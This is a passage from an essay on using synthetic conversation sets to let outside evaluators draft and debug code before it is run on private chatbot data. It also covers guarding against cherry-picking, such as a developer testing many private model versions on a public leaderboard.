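A synthetic set is useful in most of these arrangements even if its scores are wrong. In the Census Bureau's procedure, researchers use synthetic files to write and debug their code. In the double-blind design, either side can give the other a mock model or test to practise on.

Suppose an outsider wants to know whether a company's chatbot gives worse answers in Spanish. The company sends 200 synthetic conversations in the same format and languages as the private ones. The outsider uses them to write the grading instructions and debug the code, then submits the finished code for the company to run on the private conversations. Since the synthetic conversations only have to work with the code, the company can write them from a general description without using any private messages. This avoids most of the disclosure risk of trying to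 match the private scores.

Drafting this way can also make the final result more credible. Stanley and Totty compare it to a pre-analysis plan, in which researchers commit to their methods before they see the data. People who can request only a few confidential results can't easily try many analyses and report the best one.

AI developers have the same temptation. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking. Suppose a developer runs 27 versions, each with a true failure rate of 5%, on the 2,000 private conversations. If the results are independent, the best version will show a failure rate of about 4% by luck alone. The owner can remove this advantage by allowing only one final run per release, and the developer can still use the synthetic set as often as it likes.

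The outsider's plan should include analyses that showed nothing on the synthetic set. The economists who studied couples' incomes found their effect only because they asked for the result from the confidential data even though the synthetic data had shown no effect. Similarly, synthetic conversations may show no difference between English and Spanish only because whoever wrote them didn't know about one.
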